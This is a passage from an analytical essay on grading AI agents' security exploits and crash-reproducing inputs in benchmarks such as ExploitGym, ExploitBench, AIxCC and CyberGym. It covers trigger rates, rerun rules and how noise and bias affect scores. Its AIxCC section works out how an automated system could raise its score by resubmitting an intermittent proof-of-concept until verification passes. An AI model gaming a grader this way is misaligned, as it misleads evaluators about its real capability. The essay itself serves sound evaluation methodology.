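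After the agent has finished, the grader could rerun each credited submission in a fixed number of new rounds that the agent cannot repeat. This simple change would measure reliability while leaving the agent free to experiment.

### ExploitGym: one captured flag

ExploitGym requires only one success. The agent can contact the target many times, reset it to a clean state, and try again until it captures the flag or the two-hour limit expires. In the kernel tasks, each connection gets its own virtual machine, so the kernel loads at a new random address for each new connection if address randomisation is on.

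This is an any-success rule in which the time limit sets the number of runs. Suppose an agent finishes an exploit with 30 minutes left, and the exploit works 5% of the time. If each try takes one minute, including the reset, the agent gets 30 tries and a 79% chance of a flag. If each try takes ten minutes, it gets three tries and a 14% chance. The score depends on the speed of the exploit and the target as well as the trigger rate.

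Wang and colleagues count a captured flag as a success only if the exploit used the intended vulnerability, which AI judges check by examining the agent's work. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted. Reruns could not have shown that the other 90 were invalid, because an exploit for the wrong bug may work every time. Wang and colleagues also compared two of the judges with human experts on 58 cases. One judge agreed with the experts every time, while the other made two mistakes, both false confirmations. On 313 scored tasks, the two judges agreed 94% of the time, and people decided the rest.

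### Should reliability count?

Reliability should probably count as part of the skill. A failed kernel exploit often crashes the whole machine, which may alert the owner and leave a crash report that helps defenders find the bug. An attacker who gets only one chance needs an exploit that works the first time. Turning an exploit that works occasionally into a dependable one can also be a large part of the work, and a benchmark that doesn't measure reliability scores an agent that has done this work the same as one that hasn't.

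Many attackers can retry a failed exploit. A server that restarts after each crash may allow hundreds of tries, and someone attacking thousands of machines doesn't need to succeed on any particular one. An exploit with a 10% trigger rate has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 29 independent tries. A grader that requires three successes out of three would reject it 99.9% of the time, which would badly understate the danger.

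For a PoC, the any-success rule is clearly better, because the vulnerability exists and the maintainers have to fix it whether the PoC triggers it every time or one time in ten. For exploits, the right rule depends on how many tries the attacker would get, which is seldom known in a benchmark. ExploitBench and ExploitGym don't settle this. ExploitGym's flag shows that an exploit worked once, but not whether it would work again. ExploitBench requires more from each call, but it allows unlimited calls, which weakens the requirement.

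### How ClusterFuzz decides that a crash is reproducible

Developers of bug-finding services faced this choice long before developers of AI agents did. Google's glossary for ClusterFuzz defines a crash as reliably reproducible if the program "consistently crashes with the same crash state" for the same input. A crash state is a short signature taken from the crash report. This is close to an all-runs rule, but it also requires the crashes to match. An input that crashes a program in all ten runs, but in two different functions depending on what the heap contains, would not meet the definition.

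When ClusterFuzz files a bug for a frequent crash that it can't reproduce reliably, it checks the crash statistics every day and closes the bug as verified if two weeks pass without a crash. If it has not filed a bug, it closes the test case after one week without a crash.

The waiting period is a rerun rule measured in days. If a bug is still present and causes crashes at random, once a week on average, the chance of seeing no crash is about 37% over one week and 14% over two. For a bug that causes many crashes a day, two weeks without a crash are strong evidence that something changed, though the fuzzers might only be spending less time on that part of the program.

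For reproducing a crash locally, Chromium's *Reproducing Crashes from ClusterFuzz* recommends an option that feeds the input to the program 100 times, to allow for "minor flakiness". An older guide, Chromium's *Reproducing ClusterFuzz bugs*, tells developers not to spend too long rerunning a crash that ClusterFuzz has marked as unreproducible. It allows them to close the bug without fixing it if the report contains too little to work with.

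CIFuzz, a related tool that fuzzes proposed code changes before a project accepts them, allows more reruns. Android's copy of the code allows up to ten attempts to reproduce a crash, and each attempt starts a new container and feeds the input to the program 100 times. CIFuzz stops at the first crash, and a test in Android's copy checks that a crash on the last attempt still counts.

If executions were independent, a crash that occurs once in 1,000 executions would appear about 10% of the time in a container that runs 100 executions, and about 63% of the time in at least one of ten such containers. But executions in the same container share a process and therefore a memory layout, so if the bug depends on random addresses, using ten new containers matters more than repeating the execution 100 times in each.

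CIFuzz also tries the input on a recent build of the program to decide whether the proposed change caused the crash. If it cannot run that build, it assumes the change caused it. This default makes sense when a developer will look at the crash anyway, but in an automated grader a broken environment would produce a false confirmation.

### The stability bonus in kernelCTF

Google's kernelCTF programme, which pays researchers for working exploits of Linux kernel vulnerabilities, has different rules for success and reliability. When the programme's main target ran Linux 6.1, Google paid a base reward of $21,337 for an exploit that captured a flag on that target, plus a $10,000 stability bonus if the exploit captured the flag in at least 90% of test runs. An exploit that needed Google to supply the kernel's random base address could not get the bonus, because supplying it removed one of the main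 causes of failure.

A second target had an experimental defence that made the layout of kernel memory less predictable, and Google accepted only exploits that worked on it at least 70% of the time. The minimum is sensible because the defence relies on chance. An exploit that ignored the defence and succeeded by luck one time in 16 would eventually capture a flag, without showing that its author had found a way around the defence.

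Google measured the success rate with an automated job and allowed "a sane amount of re-runs if needed". The re-runs may be meant for infrastructure failures, but they could also let less reliable exploits pass. Suppose the job made ten runs and required nine successes. An exploit with a true success rate of 90% would pass 74% of the time, and one with a true rate of 80% would pass 38% of the time. If Google ran the job up to three times and accepted the best result, the 80% exploit would pass 76% of the time. In a single job of 100 runs, that exploit would reach 90 successes less than 1% of the time.

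Repeating a job is harmless if the grader does so only after an infrastructure error or adds the new runs to the old ones. If the grader keeps only the best batch, it is applying an any-success rule again.

### Intermittent crashes in the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), in which fully automated systems competed to find and patch vulnerabilities. It ended in August 2025. According to AIxCC's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), a PoC "must reliably reproduce the crash". A PoC that met this requirement earned up to two points, while any other earned nothing and counted against the system's accuracy. The scoring rules do not specify what trigger rate counts as reliable.

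The organisers multiplied a system's points on each challenge by

1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

where *r* is the share of its submissions that were accurate. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a study of the competition, describe the penalty as negligible at high accuracy and steep at low accuracy. An accuracy of 90% costs almost nothing, 50% costs 6% of the points, and 40% costs 13%.

This penalty is fairly mild for an intermittent PoC. Suppose a system has earned two points on a challenge with one reliable PoC and also has an intermittent PoC for a different bug. If the organisers accept the second PoC, the total rises to four points. If they reject it, accuracy falls to 50% and the total to 1.875. Submitting is therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of acceptance is above about 6%. These figures ignore the discount for late submissions.

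The system could even resubmit a failed PoC, because the competition's interface showed whether each submission had passed automated verification. If an intermittent PoC failed three times and passed on the fourth submission, the system would have two accurate and three inaccurate submissions, an accuracy of 40%, and 3.48 points instead of two. Failed retries were penalised, unlike in ExploitBench, but retrying could still raise the score. However, the organisers also reviewed submissions after each round and might have rejected a PoC that had passed by luck.

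The reliability requirement also made patch grading more trustworthy. To count, a patch had to stop every known PoC for a vulnerability, including those from other teams. If one of those PoCs failed to trigger the bug 30% of the time, a useless patch would appear to stop it in 30% of single runs. However, excluding intermittent PoCs meant rejecting some real bugs.

Competitors also had a reason to rerun their own PoCs before submitting them. A PoC's value fell steadily from two points to one over the time allowed for a challenge, so using 1% of that time for reruns lowered the score by 0.01 points, while a rejection in the example above lowered it by 0.125. All seven finalists nevertheless built systems that submitted PoCs as soon as possible, according to Zhang and colleagues' study.

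AIxCC also had something close to an inconclusive verdict. If the server mishandled a submission and returned a message suggesting resubmission, the failure did not affect accuracy.

### Stopping early

A grader can often stop before finishing all its runs without changing the verdict. It can stop at the first success under the any-success rule, at the first failure under the all-runs rule, and once two runs agree under a majority-of-three rule.

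With the any-success rule and a limit of 29 runs, an exploit that works 90% of the time needs 1.1 runs on average, and one that works 10% of the time needs 9.5. An invalid exploit always uses all 29. In the earlier example of 1,000 submissions, where 600 are valid with a trigger rate of 0.7 and 400 are invalid, stopping at the first success reduces the total from 29,000 runs to about 12,500, assuming a working environment. About 93% of those runs go to the invalid exploits, so saving more depends on finding quick ways to spot them, such as checking whether the script ever contacts the target.

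Early stopping is more complicated when the verdict depends on a minimum trigger rate. Suppose a grader wants to accept exploits that work 90% of the time and reject those that work 70% of the time, with at most a 5% chance of either mistake. A fixed plan needs about 40 runs. A sequential test instead keeps a running score, adding ln(0.9/0.7), or 0.25, for each success and subtracting ln(0.3/0.1), or 1.10, for each failure. The grader accepts the exploit when the score reaches 2.94 and rejects it at −2.94. Twelve straight successes are enough to accept, and three straight failures are enough to reject. On average, the test takes about 23 runs for an exploit that works 90% of the time and 17 for one that works 70% of the time.

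The stopping limits have to be set in advance. A grader that stops as soon as the measured rate looks high enough will accept too many exploits, for the same reason that a grader that chooses the best of three batches will.

### Reporting a trigger rate

An evaluator can publish the estimated trigger rate, with the number of runs and a confidence interval, instead of a yes or no. Eighteen successes in 20 runs give an estimate of 90%, with an exact 95% interval of 68% to 99%. Ninety in 100 give the same estimate, with an interval of 82% to 95%. Only the second result is strong enough to show, at that confidence level, that the exploit would meet kernelCTF's 70% minimum.

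Stopping at the first success and dividing one by the number of runs overestimates the trigger rate on average, because the sequence always ends on a success. This method gives a rate of one in three for an exploit that first works on the third run. If an exploit's true rate is 10%, the estimates average about 26%. The evaluator can avoid this bias by using the early runs only for the verdict, then making a fixed number of new runs to estimate the rate.

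A grader could run an exploit until it succeeds, up to 29 times. If it never succeeds, the grader would report "0 of 29 runs, trigger rate below 10% with 95% confidence". If it does succeed, the grader would make 20 more runs and estimate the trigger rate from those alone. Even if all 20 failed, the exploit would stay confirmed, with a low estimated rate, as long as an invalid exploit could not have produced the success signal by accident.

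The report should also state the conditions that affect the rate, such as the time limit, the number of processor cores, which defences were on, and whether each run started fresh.

Readers can then apply whichever pass rule suits their purpose. An exploit with a trigger rate of 30% would pass a single run 30% of the time, at least one of three runs 66% of the time, and all three only 3% of the time. A maintainer only needs to know that the exploit worked at least once, while someone defending a server that restarts after every crash can use the trigger rate to estimate how many tries an attacker would probably need.

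## What unstable verdicts do to benchmark scores

A benchmark score adds up many verdicts, so an exploit that works only some of the time also affects the score. It causes both bias, an error that averaging repeated evaluations does not remove, and noise, which is variation from one evaluation to the next.

### Bias and noise

Suppose an agent writes valid exploits for 60 of 100 tasks. Of these, 54 work every time and six work half the time. A grader that runs each exploit once will confirm the 54 and, on average, three of the six, so the expected score is 57%. Averaging a hundred such evaluations would still give about 57%, so the three-point shortfall is bias.

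Individual evaluations scatter around 57% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. On a benchmark of 1,000 tasks with the same mix, the standard deviation falls to 0.4 points but the bias stays at three points, so a large benchmark can produce nearly the same wrong score on every run.

Bias can also change rankings, because some agents submit more unreliable exploits than others. If a second agent has valid exploits for 62 tasks, but a fifth of those exploits each trigger only half the time, its expected score is 55.8%, so it would usually rank below the first agent despite solving more tasks. Running each exploit up to five times and accepting any success would raise its expected score to 61.6%.

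False confirmations push the score up. If *v* is the share of tasks with a valid exploit, *p̄* is the average trigger rate of those exploits, and *f* is the chance that the grader confirms something on one of the other tasks, then

expected score = *v* × *p̄* + (1 − *v*) × *f*

A false confirmation rate of 1% adds only 0.4 points to the first agent's score, with *v* = 0.6 and *p̄* = 0.95, but it matters much more when *v* is small.

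### Why low scores suffer most

Scores in open-ended detection are often low, so a few unstable verdicts can change them substantially. If an agent makes two valid findings on a 40-task benchmark, each with a trigger rate of 50%, its correct score is 5% but its expected score is 2.5%. It will score zero in a quarter of evaluations, 2.5% in half, and 5% in the remaining quarter.

For the agent with two such findings, the standard deviation is 71% of the expected score. For an agent with 24, it would be 20%, because lucky and unlucky runs partly cancel out. Comparisons between weak agents are also unreliable. About a third of the time, an agent with four of these findings would score no higher than the agent with two.

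If the grader confirms a useless submission 2% of the time, the other 38 tasks produce 0.76 false successes on average, compared with one expected true success. The expected score is then 4.4%, which is close to the correct 5% only because the false successes partly offset the missed ones.

*FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-ended benchmark in which noise can also affect the scoring weights. Models receive a project's source code and a program that feeds inputs to it, but no description of a bug. They earn points for up to three distinct crashes per challenge. On the 77 challenges, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 196 of 579 possible points and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 58.

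Each crash is worth one to five points, depending on how the three tested models did on that challenge. On 11 challenges, only one model found a crash, and it found at most two, so each crash there is worth four points. If a model's only crash on such a challenge had failed to repeat, the model would have lost four points. The challenge would also have moved into the group that no model solved, where a crash is worth five points, and the maximum score would have risen by three points. Sheng and colleagues plan to repeat each experiment so that this variation averages out.

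### Benchmarks that leave out unreliable bugs

Most benchmark developers avoid the problem by excluding bugs that don't trigger every time. ARVO includes only bugs that OSS-Fuzz labels reproducible, and this restriction carries over to CyberGym, which takes 1,368 of its 1,507 tasks from ARVO, according to *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026).

For FuzzingBrain-Bench, Sheng and colleagues run each reference PoC three times and keep the challenge only if all three runs crash in the same way. A bug that triggers half the time has a one in eight chance of passing. If 20% of the candidates were like that and the rest always triggered, the filter would reduce the share of unreliable bugs to 3% and raise the average trigger rate from 90% to 98.5%.

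The same rule applies to the inputs that models submit. An input that crashes in only some of its three runs gets the label "flaky_rounds", and one that crashes every time but in different places gets "flaky_location". Neither scores points. One submission made the program recurse until the stack overflowed. It crashed every time, but at different points in the recursive cycle. A maintainer could easily reproduce that bug, so the rule seems too strict here. The separate labels at least distinguish such cases from inputs that never crash.

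Filtering makes scores steadier, but the scores then measure little of an agent's ability to handle races. An agent could be excellent at file-parsing bugs and hopeless at race conditions, and the weakness would barely lower its CyberGym score. The gap is largest for kernels, where races are common, as in ARVO's trial on syzbot's bugs. Sheng and colleagues plan to add ThreadSanitizer, which can detect races, but if they keep requiring three identical crashes, they will still exclude bugs that trigger only occasionally.

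Evaluators can instead keep unreliable bugs and score them by trigger rate. If an exploit works in five of ten runs, the agent gets half credit. For the agent with two such findings on 40 tasks, the expected score is still 2.5%, but the standard deviation falls from 1.8 percentage points to 0.6. The score is also no longer biased, because it now measures how often the agent's exploits work. To count the real bugs an agent found, evaluators can use the same ten runs and include every exploit that worked at least once.

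This takes more machine time. At 29 runs of 11 minutes each, testing 100 kernel race conditions would take about 530 hours for each agent. A trigger rate measured on one machine may also not hold on another. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) reports on 137 software tests that an earlier study had found to pass on some runs and fail on others. On different hardware, only 62 (45%) both passed and failed, even with up to 100 reruns and a second method that puts the machine under stress. A benchmark that includes races could have the same problem, although software tests are not exploits. A race that triggers in 30% of runs on the developers' machine might almost never trigger on someone else's.

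A reasonable compromise would be to put unreliable bugs in a separate set with its own score and a fixed hardware specification. The main score would stay steady and take little compute, and readers could see from the separate score whether an agent can handle races at all.

### Verdict noise beside agent sampling

An agent can also write a different exploit each time it attempts a task. Bjarnason and colleagues ran agents on 500 programming tasks, for 60,000 runs in total. Scores from single passes through the tasks differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the median standard deviation across twelve combinations of model, agent software and temperature was 1.5 points.

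Much of the variation cancels out in the total score. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, but it solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% all five times.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a real two-point improvement takes about nine full runs per agent, and a one-point improvement takes 36. These figures assume the median standard deviation, an 80% chance of detecting the improvement and a 5% significance level. Many security benchmarks have far fewer tasks. If results on a 40-task benchmark varied as much per task, the standard deviation would be 5.3 points, and detecting even a five-point difference would take 18 runs per agent.

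Verdict noise may be small compared with the agent's own variation. In the earlier example, an agent solves 60% of tasks, and a tenth of its exploits trigger only half the time. On 500 tasks, those unreliable exploits alone would cause a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Adding the agent's own variation of 1.5 points brings the total standard deviation to 1.6. The three-point bias is a bigger concern, and running the agent more often would not reduce it. If every exploit triggered half the time, as the average kernel exploit did in the tests by Zeng and colleagues, verdict noise would reach 1.7 points and the bias would reach 30.

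ExploitBench provides some evidence of how much whole exploit attempts vary. Lee and Brumley gave each model three independent attempts at each of 41 bugs in V8. For bugs where at least one attempt built a basic exploit component inside the engine, about 60% to 80% of attempts did so. Claude Mythos Preview ran arbitrary code on 18 bugs, with a median of two successful attempts out of three.

These figures overstate how consistent the agents are because they leave out bugs on which all three attempts failed. If a bug that an agent can exploit in only 10% of attempts appears in the figures, its measured success rate will be at least one in three.

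ExploitBench's main results also count a capability if any of three attempts achieved it. If Mythos Preview's average was close to its median, a single attempt per bug would have succeeded on about 12 bugs (29% of the benchmark) instead of 18 (44%). In a separate test where the model received occasional coaching messages, the count was 16, and chance could easily explain that small a difference.

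A steady total can hide many changes in individual results. When *Patch-to-PoC* repeated its kernel test, the total fell by only four bugs, but the result changed for 18 of the 100. Eleven succeeded only the first time and seven only the second. The paper then retried the bugs that had failed both times. The third attempt added one success and later attempts added none, so 64 bugs succeeded at least once.

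### Regrading saved exploits

Regrading runs saved exploits again without using the agent, which separates verdict noise from agent sampling:

1. Run the agent several times on each task and save the final exploit from each attempt, including the ones that failed.
2. Run each saved exploit *k* times, each time on a fresh copy of the target.
3. For an exploit that succeeds *s* times, calculate *s*(*k* − *s*) / (*k*(*k* − 1)). This estimates the variance of a single verdict on that exploit.
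4. Average these values over all the exploits to get the contribution of verdict noise. Subtract it from the total variance between attempts at the same task, and the remainder comes from the agent.

For example, five attempts at each of 40 tasks produce 200 exploits. Suppose each exploit is run ten times, and 20 of them succeed in five runs while the rest succeed in all ten or none. The verdict variance is 0.28 for each of the 20 and zero for the rest, so the average over all 200 is 0.028. If the total variance is 0.11, about what Bjarnason and colleagues' median implies, verdict noise accounts for a quarter of it.

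Regrading a saved exploit is cheaper than generating a new one because it needs no language model. An attempt by Mythos Preview on ExploitBench cost $204 on average, so one more attempt at each of the 41 bugs would cost about $8,400. ExploitBench's grader takes at most a few seconds for most submissions, so grading 41 saved exploits ten times each should take less than an hour.

Evaluators have to rerun the exploits that failed as well as those that passed. If they rerun only the ones that passed, some will fail by chance and none of the earlier failures can become passes, so the score can only go down.

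No one appears to have published a regrade of this kind for a security benchmark. Lee and Brumley checked their saved transcripts and scores for signs of cheating, but did not rerun the exploits to measure their reliability. They write that two runs of the same submission produce the same result, but this may not hold for an exploit that depends on timing. Others could test this, since the benchmark's containers and the transcripts of the publicly available models are online.

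The closest published work is the audit by Ding and Wu. They ran the model GLM-5.3 once on all 1,507 CyberGym tasks and saved one final PoC per task. They replayed each PoC on the vulnerable and fixed versions and checked whether it had triggered the intended bug. They accepted the 782 PoCs that passed the differential check and produced the same type of crash as the reference PoC, in the same three functions. A language model reviewed nearly all the remaining crashes by tracing them through the source code.

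This shows whether a PoC triggers the right bug, but not whether it would do so again. Repeating each replay ten times would have tested that, along with the effect of the time limit, because Ding and Wu count a timeout as "no crash". If a PoC takes a long time to crash the fixed version, a slow host may reach the limit first, and the PoC would then pass a check that it fails on a faster machine.

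### CyberGym near its ceiling

When Wang and colleagues introduced CyberGym in 2025, the best agents solved about 20% of its tasks. *TrendAI's Ranked First on CyberGym* gives the leaderboard as of August 2026. TrendAI's own system, which combines several models with conventional fuzzing, led with 97.0%, followed by Sangfor's with 93.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol had 84.5% and Claude Mythos 5 had 83.8%.

Grader errors make up a growing share of the remaining failures as scores rise. If a grader wrongly rejects 2% of valid exploits, it causes about 0.5% of the failures of an agent that has valid exploits for 20% of tasks, but 39% of the failures of an agent that has them for 97%. Someone studying the second agent's failures to find its weaknesses would often find grader errors instead.

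The security company depthfirst argues that CyberGym has reached this stage. *depthfirst's Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* blames some of the remaining failures on limits of the test software, mismatched crash reports, and descriptions that don't fit the patch. It concludes that the gap between 90% and 95% may be weak evidence of a difference in real ability. But depthfirst doesn't report how many failures each cause explains, and it has built its own benchmark.

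TrendAI attributes the 3% of CyberGym tasks it didn't solve mainly to file formats that are extremely hard to construct. In the same article, it advises developers to track "dead tasks", which nobody can solve because test infrastructure is missing, but it doesn't say how many CyberGym has. Its 97% score shows that at least that share of tasks can be passed, so any hard ceiling must be above 90%.

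TrendAI reached that score over 60 rounds of development. If passing in any one round was enough for a task to count, even a PoC with a 10% chance of passing each round would almost certainly have been counted by the end. Such a score is hard to compare with one from a single attempt per task.

In Ding and Wu's audit, GLM-5.3 passed the differential check on 85.3% of tasks and failed on 221. In 149 of the failures, its PoC crashed both the vulnerable and patched versions, and in 20 of those it had triggered the intended bug in the vulnerable version. The grader may therefore have rejected a valid PoC in about 9% of the 221 failures.

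One of these cases involved rawspeed, a library that reads camera files. The bug let the program read past the end of a row of pixels. The patch added the missing check to the code for red and blue pixels but not green ones. GLM-5.3's PoC crashed the vulnerable version in the right place, then crashed the patched version too, apparently through the unpatched code for green pixels.

The audit found more errors among the successes. Of the 1,286 PoCs that passed, 89 had triggered a different bug, and another ten did not provide enough evidence to tell. In HarfBuzz, a text layout library, the PoC triggered a flaw in a different part of the font-reading code and passed because the fixed version happened to repair that flaw too. Without these 99 passes, the score drops to 78.8%. Counting the 20 possible false rejections as passes raises it to 80.1%, still five points below the reported score, so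 grading errors seem to have helped GLM-5.3 on balance.

Some of the errors come from the tasks themselves. Ding and Wu found inconsistencies in 338 of them (22%). In 205 tasks, the fixed version still contains a bug that matches the description. In 110, the description and the patch concern a different bug from the one in the reference crash report. Wang and colleagues had already found 18 incomplete patches and updated the affected versions, but Ding and Wu suspect that 217 fixed versions still contain some or all of the original bug.

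These numbers are uncertain because Ding and Wu judged the tasks mainly by having a language model read the code, and did not measure how often the model that reviewed the PoCs was wrong. They also tested only one agent. But the errors they describe are large compared with the gaps on the leaderboard, where the systems from Microsoft, Wiz and DARKNAVY scored 91.0%, 90.9% and 90.8%. A gap of 0.1 points is one or two tasks, so a single unreliable PoC could change the order.

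Rerunning the exploits would not fix most of these faults. They also occur outside security. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, are broken. Some of its tests reject correct solutions, and others accept incomplete ones.

### What a score report should state

Inspect Evals, a collection of tests that the UK government hosts online, includes a version of the benchmark by Wang and colleagues and a fairly good example of a score report. It gives GPT-4.1's score as 11.6% and states the version of the evaluation, the month (May 2026), the number of tasks and the command that started the run. It also lists separately the 3.1% of tasks on which the PoC crashed the fixed version too. A reader who wants to judge how stable a score is needs five pieces of information:

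- **Image digests.** A benchmark's name and version do not identify the exact files. With the digests, someone who gets a different score can check whether the targets were the same.
- **Host resources.** These include the processor type, the number of cores and whether other jobs could use them, the memory limit, the time limit, and the kernel version and settings. Memory and processor limits alone moved a programming benchmark by six points in Anthropic's experiment.
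- **The rerun rule.** The report should say how many times the grader ran each exploit, how many successes it required, and whether each run started from a fresh copy. It should also say how many times the agent attempted each task and whether the score is an average or counts the best attempt.
- **The number of inconclusive verdicts.** If a report counts grader crashes as failures, as Bulanek says CVE-Bench did, readers cannot tell a weak agent from a broken environment.
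- **The date of the grading.** Saved exploits may be graded months after the agent wrote them, so the report should give both dates. An old result may also depend on an outside service that has changed since.

A report could give most of this in a few lines: "Of 100 tasks, 57 were confirmed, 38 were rejected and 5 were inconclusive. We allowed one attempt per task. We confirmed an exploit if it succeeded at least once in ten runs, each on a fresh copy with four reserved cores, 8 GB of memory and a ten-minute limit. The exploits were written on 1 December 2026 and graded on 3 December. Image digests and kernel settings are attached." Readers could then see that the score would have been between 57% and 62% if all the checks had worked. If the evaluators also published the saved exploits, others could measure the trigger rates.
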